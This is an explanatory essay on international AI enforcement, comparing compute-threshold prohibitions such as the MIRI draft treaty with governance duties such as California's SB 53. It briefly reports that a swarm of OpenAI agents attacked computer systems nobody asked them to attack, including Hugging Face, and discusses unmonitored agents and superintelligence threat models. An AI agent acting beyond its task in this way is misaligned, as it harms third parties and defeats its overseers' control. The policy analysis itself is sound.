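# Should sanctions for unsafe AI development target specific acts or the developer's governance?

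## What an AI enforcement regime could punish

An enforcement regime for AI development would be a set of rules agreed between states, with penalties for breaking them. No binding global regime exists, but governments, companies and researchers are arguing over what one should contain, and much of that argument is about what the penalties should target. They could target particular acts, such as training a very large model without permission, or they could target the way a company runs its AI work or the way its home government supervises it, even if nothing has gone wrong. A sanction is any penalty that an authority imposes for a breach, such as a fine, the loss of a licence, a refusal to supply chips, trade or financial restrictions, or prosecution.

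### Developers, training runs and FLOP

The firms at issue are frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which build the most capable general AI models. They gather huge amounts of text and other data, buy or rent data centres full of specialised chips, train a model, test it and sell access to it. Many customers now use these models as agents, which carry out long tasks using software tools, with little human attention to each step.

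A training run is the computation that produces a model or substantially changes it. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the basic form of training, the computer feeds in a piece of data, compares the model's output with the right answer, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this for weeks or months. Nearly all of this work is multiplication and addition. Each such operation is one FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total number of FLOPs measures the size of the run.

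There are two ways to calculate the total. The first is to multiply the number of chips by the operations each chip actually performs per second and by the length of the run in seconds. Ten thousand chips running at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each for 100 days perform about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The second is to estimate it from the size of the model and its training data, using a common rule of thumb that training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or a fragment of one). A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 14.4 trillion tokens, therefore also needs about 3.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

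Regulators like compute thresholds, amounts of computation above which a training run must be reported, needs approval or is illegal. Counting operations works better than measuring money or time because the count stays roughly the same when chip prices change or when a firm doubles the number of chips to halve the length of a run. The count is still only a proxy for what the finished model can do, since better training methods get more ability out of the same number of operations.

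### Offence and offender

Ordinary criminal law mostly punishes specific acts. To convict someone of burglary, a court must establish that they entered a building without permission, intending to steal. The defendant's character matters mainly at sentencing, when the judge considers previous convictions and the risk of reoffending. Courts have resisted giving it a larger role. In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it a crime to be addicted to narcotics, even for someone who had never used or possessed them in California. Six years later, in *Powell v. Texas*, the Court upheld an alcoholic's conviction for public drunkenness because going out while drunk was an act.

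Regulators are much more willing to penalise a business for how it is run. A haulage company can lose its operating licence for lacking a proper system for maintaining its lorries, even if none has crashed. Few people would find that unjust in the way Robinson's conviction was, because the company chose its maintenance arrangements, can change them, and knew the licence conditions from the start. So the objection to punishing people for what they are applies only weakly to firms, though a firm can fairly complain if nobody told it what good arrangements look like.

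AI enforcement could be act-based, penalising defined conduct such as training above a set limit without permission, or governance-based, penalising an organisation or state for conditions such as missing safety controls or weak supervision.

### Trigger, duty and breach

People can easily misclassify a law under this scheme because they confuse its trigger, duty and breach. The trigger is what brings an actor under the law, the duty is what the law then requires, and the breach is the specific failure it penalizes.

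Suppose a law requires every firm that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to write and follow a safety framework, meaning the developer's own rules for testing, securing and releasing models and for stopping when the risks are too high. In the terms used here, this is governance-based enforcement with a compute trigger, although the compute threshold makes it look act-based. Training above the threshold is legal. The threshold only determines which firms must have a framework, and the law penalizes firms for failing to follow theirs.

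The reverse combination is also possible, because a law that regulates entities can punish specific acts. Entity-based regulation applies to a firm because of its characteristics, such as spending more than a certain sum on AI research, rather than because of one model it makes. Such a law could still flatly prohibit unapproved training runs.

Breaching a governance duty is also an act or omission, and it can be a specific one. According to the UK Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill obliges operators of essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours, and raises the fines for those who cut corners. Incident reporting is clearly a governance matter, yet reporting an attack after 30 hours is as definite an offence as an unlicensed training run. The choice is therefore more precisely between rules on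 particular conduct and standards for the condition of an organisation than between "acts" and "governance".

A speed limit is a rule, and "drive with due care" is a standard. The legislature sets the speed limit in advance, so a court needs only a speed camera reading to apply it. With the standard, someone has to judge afterwards whether the driving was careful enough. A requirement to keep "effective" monitoring of AI agents is also a standard. Regulators can break it into rules, such as appointing a named officer, keeping logs for a year and reporting within a day. Breaches of these rules are easier to prove, but a firm can follow all of them without anyone reading the logs.

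Rules on conduct are also hard to draft, because drafters must decide which conduct to name. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), by the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, reviews a book by Matthijs Maas that offers one answer. Maas doubts that banning AI techniques would work, because the techniques either have both harmful and harmless uses or do not map neatly onto identifiable harms. Red lines have a better historical record, but someone must specify the harm they are meant to prevent. Maas would rather have rules target what AI systems can do. A compute threshold avoids all of these difficulties by specifying a quantity, but it prohibits something that is not harmful in itself.

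### Firm A and Firm B

Two hypothetical companies illustrate the difference. Both spend heavily on AI research and are subject to a law that requires approval for any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

Firm A is careful. It follows its safety framework, outside evaluators work in its offices, and its staff report incidents promptly. It applies for approval for a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP but gets tired of waiting and starts the run while the application is pending, and no harm results.

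Firm B has never trained anything above 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so it has never needed approval. It has thousands of agents working on its own software and its customers'. No one monitors them, and an employee who noticed something alarming would have nobody to tell. No harm is known to have happened there either.

The outcome for each of the two firms depends as much on the trigger as on the duty. In the table, the compute trigger covers only firms that train above 10²⁶ FLOP, while the spending trigger covers both firms.

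| Trigger | Duty | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Get approval for large runs | In breach | Not covered |
| Compute | Keep working safety controls | Complies | Not covered |
| Spending | Get approval for large runs | In breach | Complies |
| Spending | Keep working safety controls | Complies | In breach |

Only one of the four designs reaches Firm B, and none reaches both firms. As the second row shows, a legislature could adopt a demanding governance duty and still miss the worst-governed company in the market if the duty applies only above a compute threshold.

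It is also doubtful that Firm A should pass the governance test so easily. If a company's managers start a prohibited run because the paperwork is slow, the run is both an offence and evidence that the company's controls are weaker than they look on paper.

### Whom the penalties could reach

A penalty could fall on the state, the firm, the firm's officers or its suppliers. International law ordinarily binds states. But Chesterman observes that a small number of private firms determine what frontier AI gets built, how quickly, with what safeguards and when the public gets it, while states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the firms themselves. A penalty on the firm would most directly affect the party making these decisions. The argument for also penalizing the state is that companies can move, or threaten to move, to whichever country has the laxest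 rules.

Prosecuting an officer (one of the people who run the firm) is fairly straightforward at Firm A, where an identifiable person ordered the run to begin. At Firm B the wrong is that many people failed to act, and a prosecutor would struggle to show whose failure it was unless the law had already made a particular officer responsible for monitoring.

An authority might punish suppliers, such as chip makers and data-centre owners, for serving a developer that has broken the rules, or it might punish the developer by ordering suppliers to stop serving it. Suppliers and developers also overlap. Anthropic is a major customer for data-centre capacity from Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer SpaceXAI, as Berkowitz noted in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (2026).

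Existing chip controls are not sanctions in the sense used here. The United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China just before the two countries' presidents met in November 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Such controls apply to a country because it is a strategic rival. A Chinese developer could not get them lifted just by improving its safety practices, so the controls give it no reason to improve them.

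### International rules in December 2026

Chesterman describes the international response to AI so far as fragmented and "overwhelmingly non-binding". In 2024 the United Nations counted seven leading AI governance initiatives and found that only the G7 members had joined all of them, while a hundred states had joined none. Researchers have drafted treaties with prohibitions and penalties, but no government has adopted one.

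The largest developers have since asked for restraint themselves. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. His first reason was that AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors. His second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The second reason bears on what sanctions should target, because a limit on training runs governs how a firm makes a model but not how closely the firm watches it afterwards. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed within hours, and by the end of the day the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, as Berkowitz reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

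Amodei's "pacing" plan had three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common standards and limits on the pace among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as anyone can verify it. He said explicitly that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic immediately committed itself to the first step, and its policy chief, Sarah Heck, also asked for a US law that could block models that prove unsafe. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya replied that the plan would concentrate power in Anthropic's hands. Berkowitz doubted that companies with so much money at stake would hold back without assurance that their competitors would too, which is largely why voluntary restraint leads people to talk about penalties.

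In November Amodei followed with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for legislation that combines both approaches. Its requirements for risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators concern how a firm governs itself. The other two elements, speed limits on AI that improves itself and a slower pace at the frontier, would restrict what a firm may do. By then the White House had its own voluntary accord with developers.

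Governments have gone less far. On the eve of a G20 ministers' meeting in September, a White House official said Washington would press members not to create new AI oversight bodies (Stan, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, 2026). *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2026) lists the six themes the ministers agreed on. "Pro-innovation policy frameworks" came first, and safety was not included.

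The United States and China agreed that month to hold regular talks on AI and open a channel for incidents, according to matching statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, later said they also expected to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 19 November the two presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, BigGo Finance reported. A promise to warn each other of incidents is at least a recognisable duty, but it applies to governments rather than developers.

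Britain has the most developed proposal now before governments. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that the country would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. The Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails:

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents.
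- Independent experts can check that developers are managing those risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The second and third are governance duties, and Firm B would fail both. Firm A's unapproved run would breach none of the four as they stand. The announcement sets no trigger or penalty, so it is not yet clear which firms the compact would cover or what would happen to one that ignored it. Some of the detail may come soon, since Britain's AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, is due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami in December. A British statute will take longer because the government wants international agreement before it brings in a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

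## The case for penalising specific acts

The four guardrails in Britain's proposal describe how a well-run AI industry would behave but do not prohibit any specific act. Supporters of act-based enforcement would start with such prohibitions. A firm or government can reliably obey a rule only if it can work out beforehand what would break it, and an authority that punishes a breach should be able to identify when it happened.

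### Legality and fair notice

The underlying idea is the principle of legality, which holds that people should be punished only for conduct the law had already defined as an offence, and no more heavily than the law already allowed. Article 15 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which most states have joined, forbids retroactive offences and retroactive increases in punishment. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, also requires judges to read the definition of a crime narrowly and to resolve doubts in favour of the accused.

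In *Papachristou v. City of Jacksonville* (1972), the US Supreme Court struck down a vagrancy ordinance that covered "habitual loafers", among others, because an ordinary person could not tell what it prohibited and the police could use it against anyone they disliked. A vague offence therefore threatens equal treatment as well as fair notice. The principle is strictest in criminal law, but it also protects companies. In *FCC v. Fox Television Stations* (2012), the Court set aside a regulator's decisions against two broadcasters because the regulator had tightened its indecency policy after the programmes aired.

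A compute limit meets this standard well. Before starting a training run, a developer can multiply a few numbers to see whether the run would be legal, and the calculation is the same in China as in the United States. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by leading developers, makes a similar argument in its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute. It says regulators can apply compute-based safety measures consistently and objectively, though it would prefer to measure what models can do once the methods are good enough.

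Equal treatment matters even more between rival states than between firms in one country. If American officials declared a Chinese laboratory badly governed, the Chinese government would ask whether they had judged American laboratories as harshly, and the officials would find that hard to prove. If sanctions instead depended on exceeding a numerical limit, both governments could check whether a laboratory had done so.

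Measuring an offence also helps an authority keep the penalty in proportion. A run that exceeds the limit by 5% because an engineer misjudged its length is less serious than one that exceeds it tenfold. The authority also knows when to end the sanction, because the developer has only to stop the run, give up whatever it produced and pay the fine. A firm sanctioned for poor governance has to persuade the regulator that its governance has improved, and a suspicious regulator can always ask for further changes.

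### The MIRI draft

The most detailed attempt to write such rules comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit whose researchers think that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a model treaty of fifteen articles with a commentary. They describe its numbers as best guesses and accept that governments do not yet have the will to adopt it. The parties would be states. The United States and China would at first be the only members of the treaty's Executive Council, and a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate monitoring.

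The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Waiting for proof of that ability would be unsafe, so the draft prohibits steps that come much earlier and are easier to measure, mainly training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP is legal only with written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. The applicant must disclose its code, data and estimated total computation, and may use only techniques on an approved list. The Technical Body can then ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause if it sees something worrying. Runs below 10²² FLOP need no permission.

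The draft also specifies how developers must count operations. They must use the number performed or its equivalent in a standard 16-bit number format, whichever is higher, so they cannot lower the total by switching to a less precise format. The definition of a training run covers initial training, fine-tuning and other later adjustments, so developers cannot leave any of this work out of the total by calling it something else.

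Models that already exist when the agreement takes effect would remain legal to use, including the many trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Their owners could train them further, using at most 10²³ FLOP. This respects the rule against retroactive punishment, though the stated reason is the practical one that many of these models are already public and nobody can recall them.

A separate limit would bar anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a declared and monitored site. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, far more than most hobbyists can afford. States would have 120 days to bring every larger cluster into a declared facility, but owners could keep their chips and use them remotely.

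The chip limit backs up the training limit. At a realistic but optimistic speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Someone who stayed within the chip limit could therefore reach 10²² FLOP and enter the approval band unnoticed in 7.3 days, but would need two years to reach the ban at 10²⁴ FLOP. The chip limit also creates a second offence that is easier to prove than the first, because having 200 undeclared chips in a warehouse is a breach whatever they have been computing.

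The restrictions on research are much harder to reconcile with fair notice. Scher and colleagues would restrict four kinds of work:

- methods that make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways of spreading training across many sites to escape monitoring
- improvements in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would stay legal. A division of the Technical Body would decide which restricted work to monitor and which to prohibit. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited work.

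A researcher can count chips and operations, but cannot easily tell in advance whether an idea will "significantly increase model capabilities toward superintelligent performance". Under the draft, researchers could ask the division for a ruling, much as taxpayers ask a tax authority, and each state would need an agency that keeps in touch with researchers and explains the categories to them. That is better than leaving them to guess, but the offence would still depend on the opinion of a committee, which could change its mind. The paper presenting the draft calls restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but defends it as necessary because a limit on computation alone would not stop AI from improving through better methods.

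### One training run under four proposals

Suppose a developer plans a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training data. By the rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run needs

10¹¹ × 10¹³ × 6 = 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The six comes from the two halves of a training step. To produce an output, the computer multiplies by each parameter and adds the result to a running total, which is two operations. Working back from the error to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as much arithmetic, or four more operations.

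Whether this run would be an offence depends on which treaty is in force. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compared eight proposals for enforcing international AI agreements and found that four specify compute limits. The four are the MIRI draft, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues, *A Narrow Path* (2025) by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human* (2025) by Anthony Aguirre.

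| Proposal | Monitored or licensed above | Banned above | A run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²² | 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No such tier | 10²⁵ | Ignored |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | Ignored, unless the hardware is too fast |
| Aguirre | 10²⁵ | 10²⁷ | Ignored, unless the hardware is too fast |

The qualification in the last two rows matters in practice. Miotti and colleagues would also require a licence for hardware that performs more than 10¹⁷ operations a second, and Aguirre for hardware above 10¹⁸. The run would take nearly two years at the lower speed and about 70 days at the higher, so a developer who wanted to finish in less than 70 days would need a licence under both proposals. Ten thousand chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, would finish in about 17 days. Their combined speed, 4 × 10¹⁸, is above both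 licensing limits but below the speeds that the two proposals would ban outright, 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰.

Thresholds in older proposals also vary, and *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) found a range from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP. Tolga Bilge's treaty would reserve anything above 10²³ FLOP for a joint international laboratory, so our developer could not carry out its run. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP, which the run would not reach. Miotti helped to write both the 2023 proposal with the 10²¹ threshold and *A Narrow Path*, where licensing starts at a figure ten thousand times higher.

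Nobody knows how much computation makes AI dangerous. Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what models can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore set a computation limit below the level at which they expected danger, to leave room for better methods. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), a talk three months before the draft appeared, Scher compared the situation to driving towards a cliff in fog. He also gave the limit for unmonitored chips as eight H100-equivalents, half the later figure.

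The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked experts about 98 statements. They generally agreed that there should be several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, but disagreed about what role training compute should play.

An arbitrary number can still make a good rule, as speed limits show. But the further the limit lies below the point of real danger, the harder it is to justify a severe penalty for a small excess. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and none had caused a catastrophe. A low limit is easiest to defend if the usual consequence of crossing it is an order to stop and a fine.

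### Staying just below the limit

Firms can plan around any bright line. A developer that wants the most capable model it can legally build will plan a run of 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP and spend its money on better data and methods. The resulting model may be about as dangerous as one trained just over the line. The developer might also split the training into several runs. The draft caps each later training run on a finished model at 10²³ FLOP but does not make clear whether successive runs count as one.

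The approval band is a good answer to most of this. Under the MIRI draft, a developer training at 9.9 × 10²³ FLOP is almost a hundred times over the 10²² FLOP level at which approval becomes compulsory. Inspectors from two governments have seen its code, and the Technical Body can stop the run. If the developer requests a fourth round of additional training, the inspectors can refuse. Staying just below the ban therefore gains a firm much less than it would if everything under that line were unregulated. A firm could avoid the approval requirement by staying below 10²² FLOP, but it would then have only a hundredth of the computation.

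The offence within the band is still a specific act, because the developer either had written approval when it started or did not. But the decision to approve is discretionary. The November text lets either inspector withhold approval and sets no deadline for an answer. An earlier version of *Article IV*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, treated 30 days of silence as consent, although the authority could extend the period and an applicant could only appeal against excessive delay. The earlier text was fairer to applicants on this point, because a firm like Firm A, which started its run because it was tired of waiting, would at least have had a date to wait for.

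Governments can also change the threshold, and they will have to as training methods improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2025) recommends that any threshold come with a mechanism for updating it. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Miotti and Akash Wasil proposed a meeting in Geneva at least once a year to review the threshold, while Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler thought that revisions might be needed every couple of months. The MIRI draft would let the head of the Technical Body change the limits immediately if delay would be a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

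Frequent revision makes the line harder to exploit, but it also removes some of the certainty that made a line attractive. A developer could begin a legal run on Monday and find it above the limit on Thursday. The draft has no rule for runs already under way when the limit falls, but one would be easy to add. An emergency change might require the developer to pause at once but penalise it only if it refused. That would keep the response fast and preserve the ban on retroactive punishment.

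### From suspicion to sanctions

Suppose the MIRI draft is in force and one member state suspects that a data centre in another is carrying out our run of 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the second state's own authorities find the run, they must report it and halt it. If they do not, the first state can use Article XI, the dispute procedure, by notifying the other government and informing the Executive Council and the head of the Technical Body. The accused state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide clarification within five days. This part of the draft is modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which allows up to ten days for clarification.

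On ten thousand chips, the run would last about 17 days, so even a complaint filed a week after the start could lead to a ruling before the run finished. Scher and colleagues chose short deadlines hoping that governments would wait for a ruling before acting on their own.

If the explanation is unsatisfactory, the complaining state can ask the Executive Council to intervene. The Council can have the Technical Body gather documents, or it can order a challenge inspection, which requires the accused state to open the site within 24 hours. If the Council finds a violation, Article XI lets it require more monitoring or restrictions, make the state give up AI hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend "Protective Actions" under Article XII.

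Nobody has to prove what the developer intended, because Article II contains a presumption that any unauthorised AI development beyond the limits in Article IV aims to create superintelligence. This is useful because a developer will always say, perhaps truthfully, that it was building a better chatbot. But a great deal then depends on one number. Exceeding a limit may be only a minor regulatory offence, and the presumption treats it as part of an attempt to build something that could destroy humanity.

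The draft has two other gaps. First, the Council makes its "proactive" decisions by consensus. These presumably include findings of violation, and no rule requires an accused member to stand aside, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. Second, the draft defines its offences far more carefully than its penalties. Its article on research requires national penalties to be proportionate and strong enough to deter, but Article XI has no scale that matches breaches to consequences. The principle of legality covers punishments as well as offences, so a better version would include such a scale. It might begin with a compulsory halt and a fine that rises with the excess computation, and allow restrictions on chip supplies only if the state refuses to stop the run or is caught again.

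Article XII applies when there is credible evidence that a state or anyone else is carrying out activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the agreement, or is about to. Except in an emergency, members must first try other measures, such as trade restrictions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, a member may sabotage the project with cyberattacks, seize chips or, in extreme cases, attack the facility. It must publicly explain its purpose, identify its targets and state the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop once the coalition certifies that the activity has ended, or once the state has verifiably given up or destroyed the hardware.

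The article also forbids members to use these measures as a pretext for regime change, for taking territory or resources, or for wider military aims. This may be the best argument for penalising acts when the target is a state, because the government only has to switch off a training run or surrender some chips, which it can do without changing its constitution or its leaders. If the complaint were about how the country governs its AI industry, the demands could grow until they amounted to a change of government. Leaders who expect to lose power whatever they do have little reason to cooperate.

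Even the draft does not penalise only specific acts. States that never join would normally be unable to buy AI chips from members, whether or not they had trained anything. In his talk, Scher suggested that countries that broke the rules, or stayed outside and continued dangerous development, might have to become pariah states like North Korea. Pariah status has no obvious end date, and a country with that status may reasonably doubt that stopping one training run would end it.

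### The objection to pre-emptive force

Most people who read the draft will object to bombing a data centre over a training run, and the legal objection is serious. Article XII relies on Article 51 of the UN Charter, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers extend this to an attack that is about to happen, but a training run is not an attack, and it might be years before anyone knew whether the resulting model was dangerous. Members could promise each other not to treat a strike as aggression, as the draft provides, but they could not promise this on behalf of a country that had never joined. Article 103 also makes Charter obligations override those in any other treaty.

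The practical objection is worse. The state under attack might have nuclear weapons, and the evidence might be wrong.

Scher and colleagues answer that superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone, and that acting only after the attack would be too late. They also argue that states already use force against weapons programmes that frighten them, with or without a treaty, citing the strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as one precedent, and that leaders who understood the danger would be willing to do the same against AI. On this view, an agreement that did not mention force would leave it unregulated, while an explicit one can limit it to particular targets and require governments to try other means first. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) goes further and presents the agreement as a way to prevent military conflict, since it gives frightened governments inspections, a disputes procedure and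 an orderly way to withdraw.

The argument for writing the limits down is sound if one accepts that states would act anyway, but it does less to show that the limits would hold. The attacking state decides for itself whether its evidence is credible and whether the emergency is too urgent for sanctions. The Executive Council reviews the attack only afterwards, and an attacker that sits on the Council can presumably block an adverse finding. Article XII also applies to breaches of the research restrictions, so the draft allows its harshest measure for the offence it defines most vaguely.

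There is also some tension in the reasoning about deterrence. The commentary on Article XII says the threat of force is needed to deter states that wrongly see superintelligence as a prize. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), published the same month, argues that some powerful actors are so attracted by the prize that nobody can deter them, and that a coalition must make it impossible for them to build superintelligence. If *The Coalition* is right, force would be used more often than the words "last resort" suggest.

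None of this counts against the training limit itself. A regime could adopt the limits on computation and chips, keep the five-day procedure, and impose no penalties beyond fines, trade restrictions and denying access to chips. Those who share MIRI's estimate of the danger would think such a regime too weak to rely on, but governments that do not share it would find it much easier to sign up to.

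## The case for penalising a firm's governance

People who want penalties to target a developer's governance point out that a developer could obey every limit on chips and training runs and still be dangerous. An employee might steal its most valuable research, or its AI agents might run for weeks with nobody watching them. In such cases, regulators would have no prohibited training run to punish, and the fault lies in how managers run the firm.

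### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) made the fullest case for this approach in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. They wanted American law to regulate the companies that build the most powerful AI systems, of which they counted five to ten in the United States. They preferred this to regulating models or uses of AI, both of which state legislators had tried. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Texas's HB 1709 regulated uses of AI so broadly that a business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media.

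Under the proposal's sample trigger, the law would cover a company that had spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or planned to spend that much in the current one, counting only work towards general-purpose models. Because planned spending is included, the law would reach a well-funded start-up before its first large training run. The figure is only an illustration. Other possible triggers in the proposal are spending on computation alone, or a combination of spending and FLOP.

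Legislators would not have to revise a spending figure often, since the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the models do. This is an advantage because revision is awkward. An American agency can update a definition faster than a legislature can, but the agency's version is easier to challenge in court, as Bullock and colleagues explained in *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (2024).

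Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that AI developers are much more like banks than drug companies. US regulators approve medicines one product at a time. A drug takes years to develop, and once it has left the factory, hardly anything the manufacturer does can make it riskier. Many of the rules for a bank depend on the bank itself, for example on its size. A bank's products change quickly, it provides them continuously, and a failure in its internal processes can make a safe product dangerous overnight. An AI developer likewise keeps changing its models, connects them to new tools and watches for attacks, and a lapse in any of this could affect hundreds of millions of users.

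The comparison fits less well when a developer publishes a model's parameters for anyone to download. The developer cannot withdraw or repair those copies, so checks before release matter more than good management afterwards.

They give three examples of dangers that a rule about models would miss:

- A developer guards a powerful algorithmic secret badly, and a foreign adversary steals it and builds powerful models of its own.
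- A developer fails to vet its staff, and an insider sabotages its safety systems.
- A developer quietly abolishes an internal safeguard against such failures.

Act-based law can deal with part of this. Theft and sabotage are already crimes, but the developer would be the victim of both, even though it was the party that could have prevented them. Abolishing a safeguard is even harder to punish, because closing a committee or dismissing a safety team is not an offence unless a law already requires the firm to have one.

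Models can also be dangerous in combination. Suppose a developer has a very capable agent that lacks secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has it. Each might pass a safety test on its own, and the risk would depend on whether the firm kept them apart.

Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a law applying only once a model showed dangerous abilities would give developers a reason not to look for them. Penalties could have the same effect. An authority that punished firms for having dangerous models would catch a firm that tested carefully and reported the results, but miss one that never tested. A governance duty avoids this problem because a firm breaches it by failing to test.

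They take no position on how demanding the duties should be. The lightest they describe is disclosure, such as a regular report on any dangerous abilities the firm has found and the precautions it has taken. With regular reports, nobody has to decide whether an updated model counts as a new one. Legislators could go further and require a written risk plan, a chief risk officer who answers to the board, or independent auditors for the riskiest decisions. The heaviest version would resemble nuclear regulation, with operating licences and constant inspections.

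### Penalising a firm under its own plan

To punish bad governance, a regulator has to know what good governance would be, but in a fast-moving industry the firms usually know more about that than the regulator does. Other industries have dealt with this problem through management-based regulation, which Cary Coglianese and David Lazer analysed in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003). Under this approach, each firm studies its own risks and writes a plan for controlling them. The regulator penalises the firm if the plan is missing or inadequate, or if the firm ignores it.

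Coglianese and Lazer compared compulsory planning with requiring every firm to use the same equipment or procedure, and with limiting results such as a factory's pollution. They concluded that compulsory planning is most useful when firms differ too much for a common procedure and inspectors cannot easily measure the result. Frontier AI seems to meet both conditions, because developers work in different ways and inspectors cannot measure a catastrophe that has not happened.

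American food safety rules for seafood and meat are one example. They require a processor to work out where contamination could occur and set a limit at each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. Staff must record the readings and follow a written procedure if one falls outside the limit. An inspector can use these records to check what happened months earlier.

Suppose an AI law requires each large developer to file a plan for supervising its agents by a set deadline. A missing plan is easy to prove, but it may be the least serious failure, since a firm can supervise its agents well without a written plan.

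Proving that a plan is inadequate takes judgement. A firm might file a forty-page plan that promises only that staff will review its agents' work "where appropriate". The regulator would have to show that a competent developer would have promised more, which would require expert witnesses, other firms' plans or a published minimum standard.

If the firm ignores its plan, its own files will contain the evidence. For example, it may have promised that someone would look at every serious alert within 24 hours, while its records show 4,000 unopened alerts. Because the firm wrote the rule, it can hardly claim it didn't know about it.

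A law that penalised only broken promises would encourage firms to promise very little. A firm that promised to review alerts "where appropriate" could leave 4,000 of them unopened and still comply. The regulator therefore also needs the power to reject a weak plan, though this is the decision a firm can most easily dispute.

There is some evidence that compulsory planning changes behaviour. Lori Bennear's *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007) compared factories in American states that required pollution-prevention plans with factories in states that did not. Toxic releases fell more where plans were compulsory, but the effect faded after about six years, perhaps because the early plans had already found the cheap improvements.

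### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

Two American states have written this approach into law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Its main duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. They must publish a safety framework explaining how they test for catastrophic risks, protect their models from theft, manage the dangers of models they use internally and make sure staff follow the framework. They must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

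Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model. They have 15 days to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident, and 24 hours to alert an authority if lives are in imminent danger. The law protects employees who work on safety when they report serious dangers, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to do so. Safety employees at Firm B, the badly supervised company in the earlier example, had nobody to report such dangers to.

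The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer that does any of the following:

- fails to publish or send in a required document
- makes a false or misleading statement that the law forbids
- fails to report an incident
- fails to follow its own framework

SB 53 penalises missing plans and ignored plans, but does little about inadequate ones. A framework that left out a required topic would break the law, while one that covered every topic with weak commitments probably would not. The fines are also small for companies of this size. For a firm that spends $1 billion a year on research, a $1 million fine equals less than nine hours of that spending.

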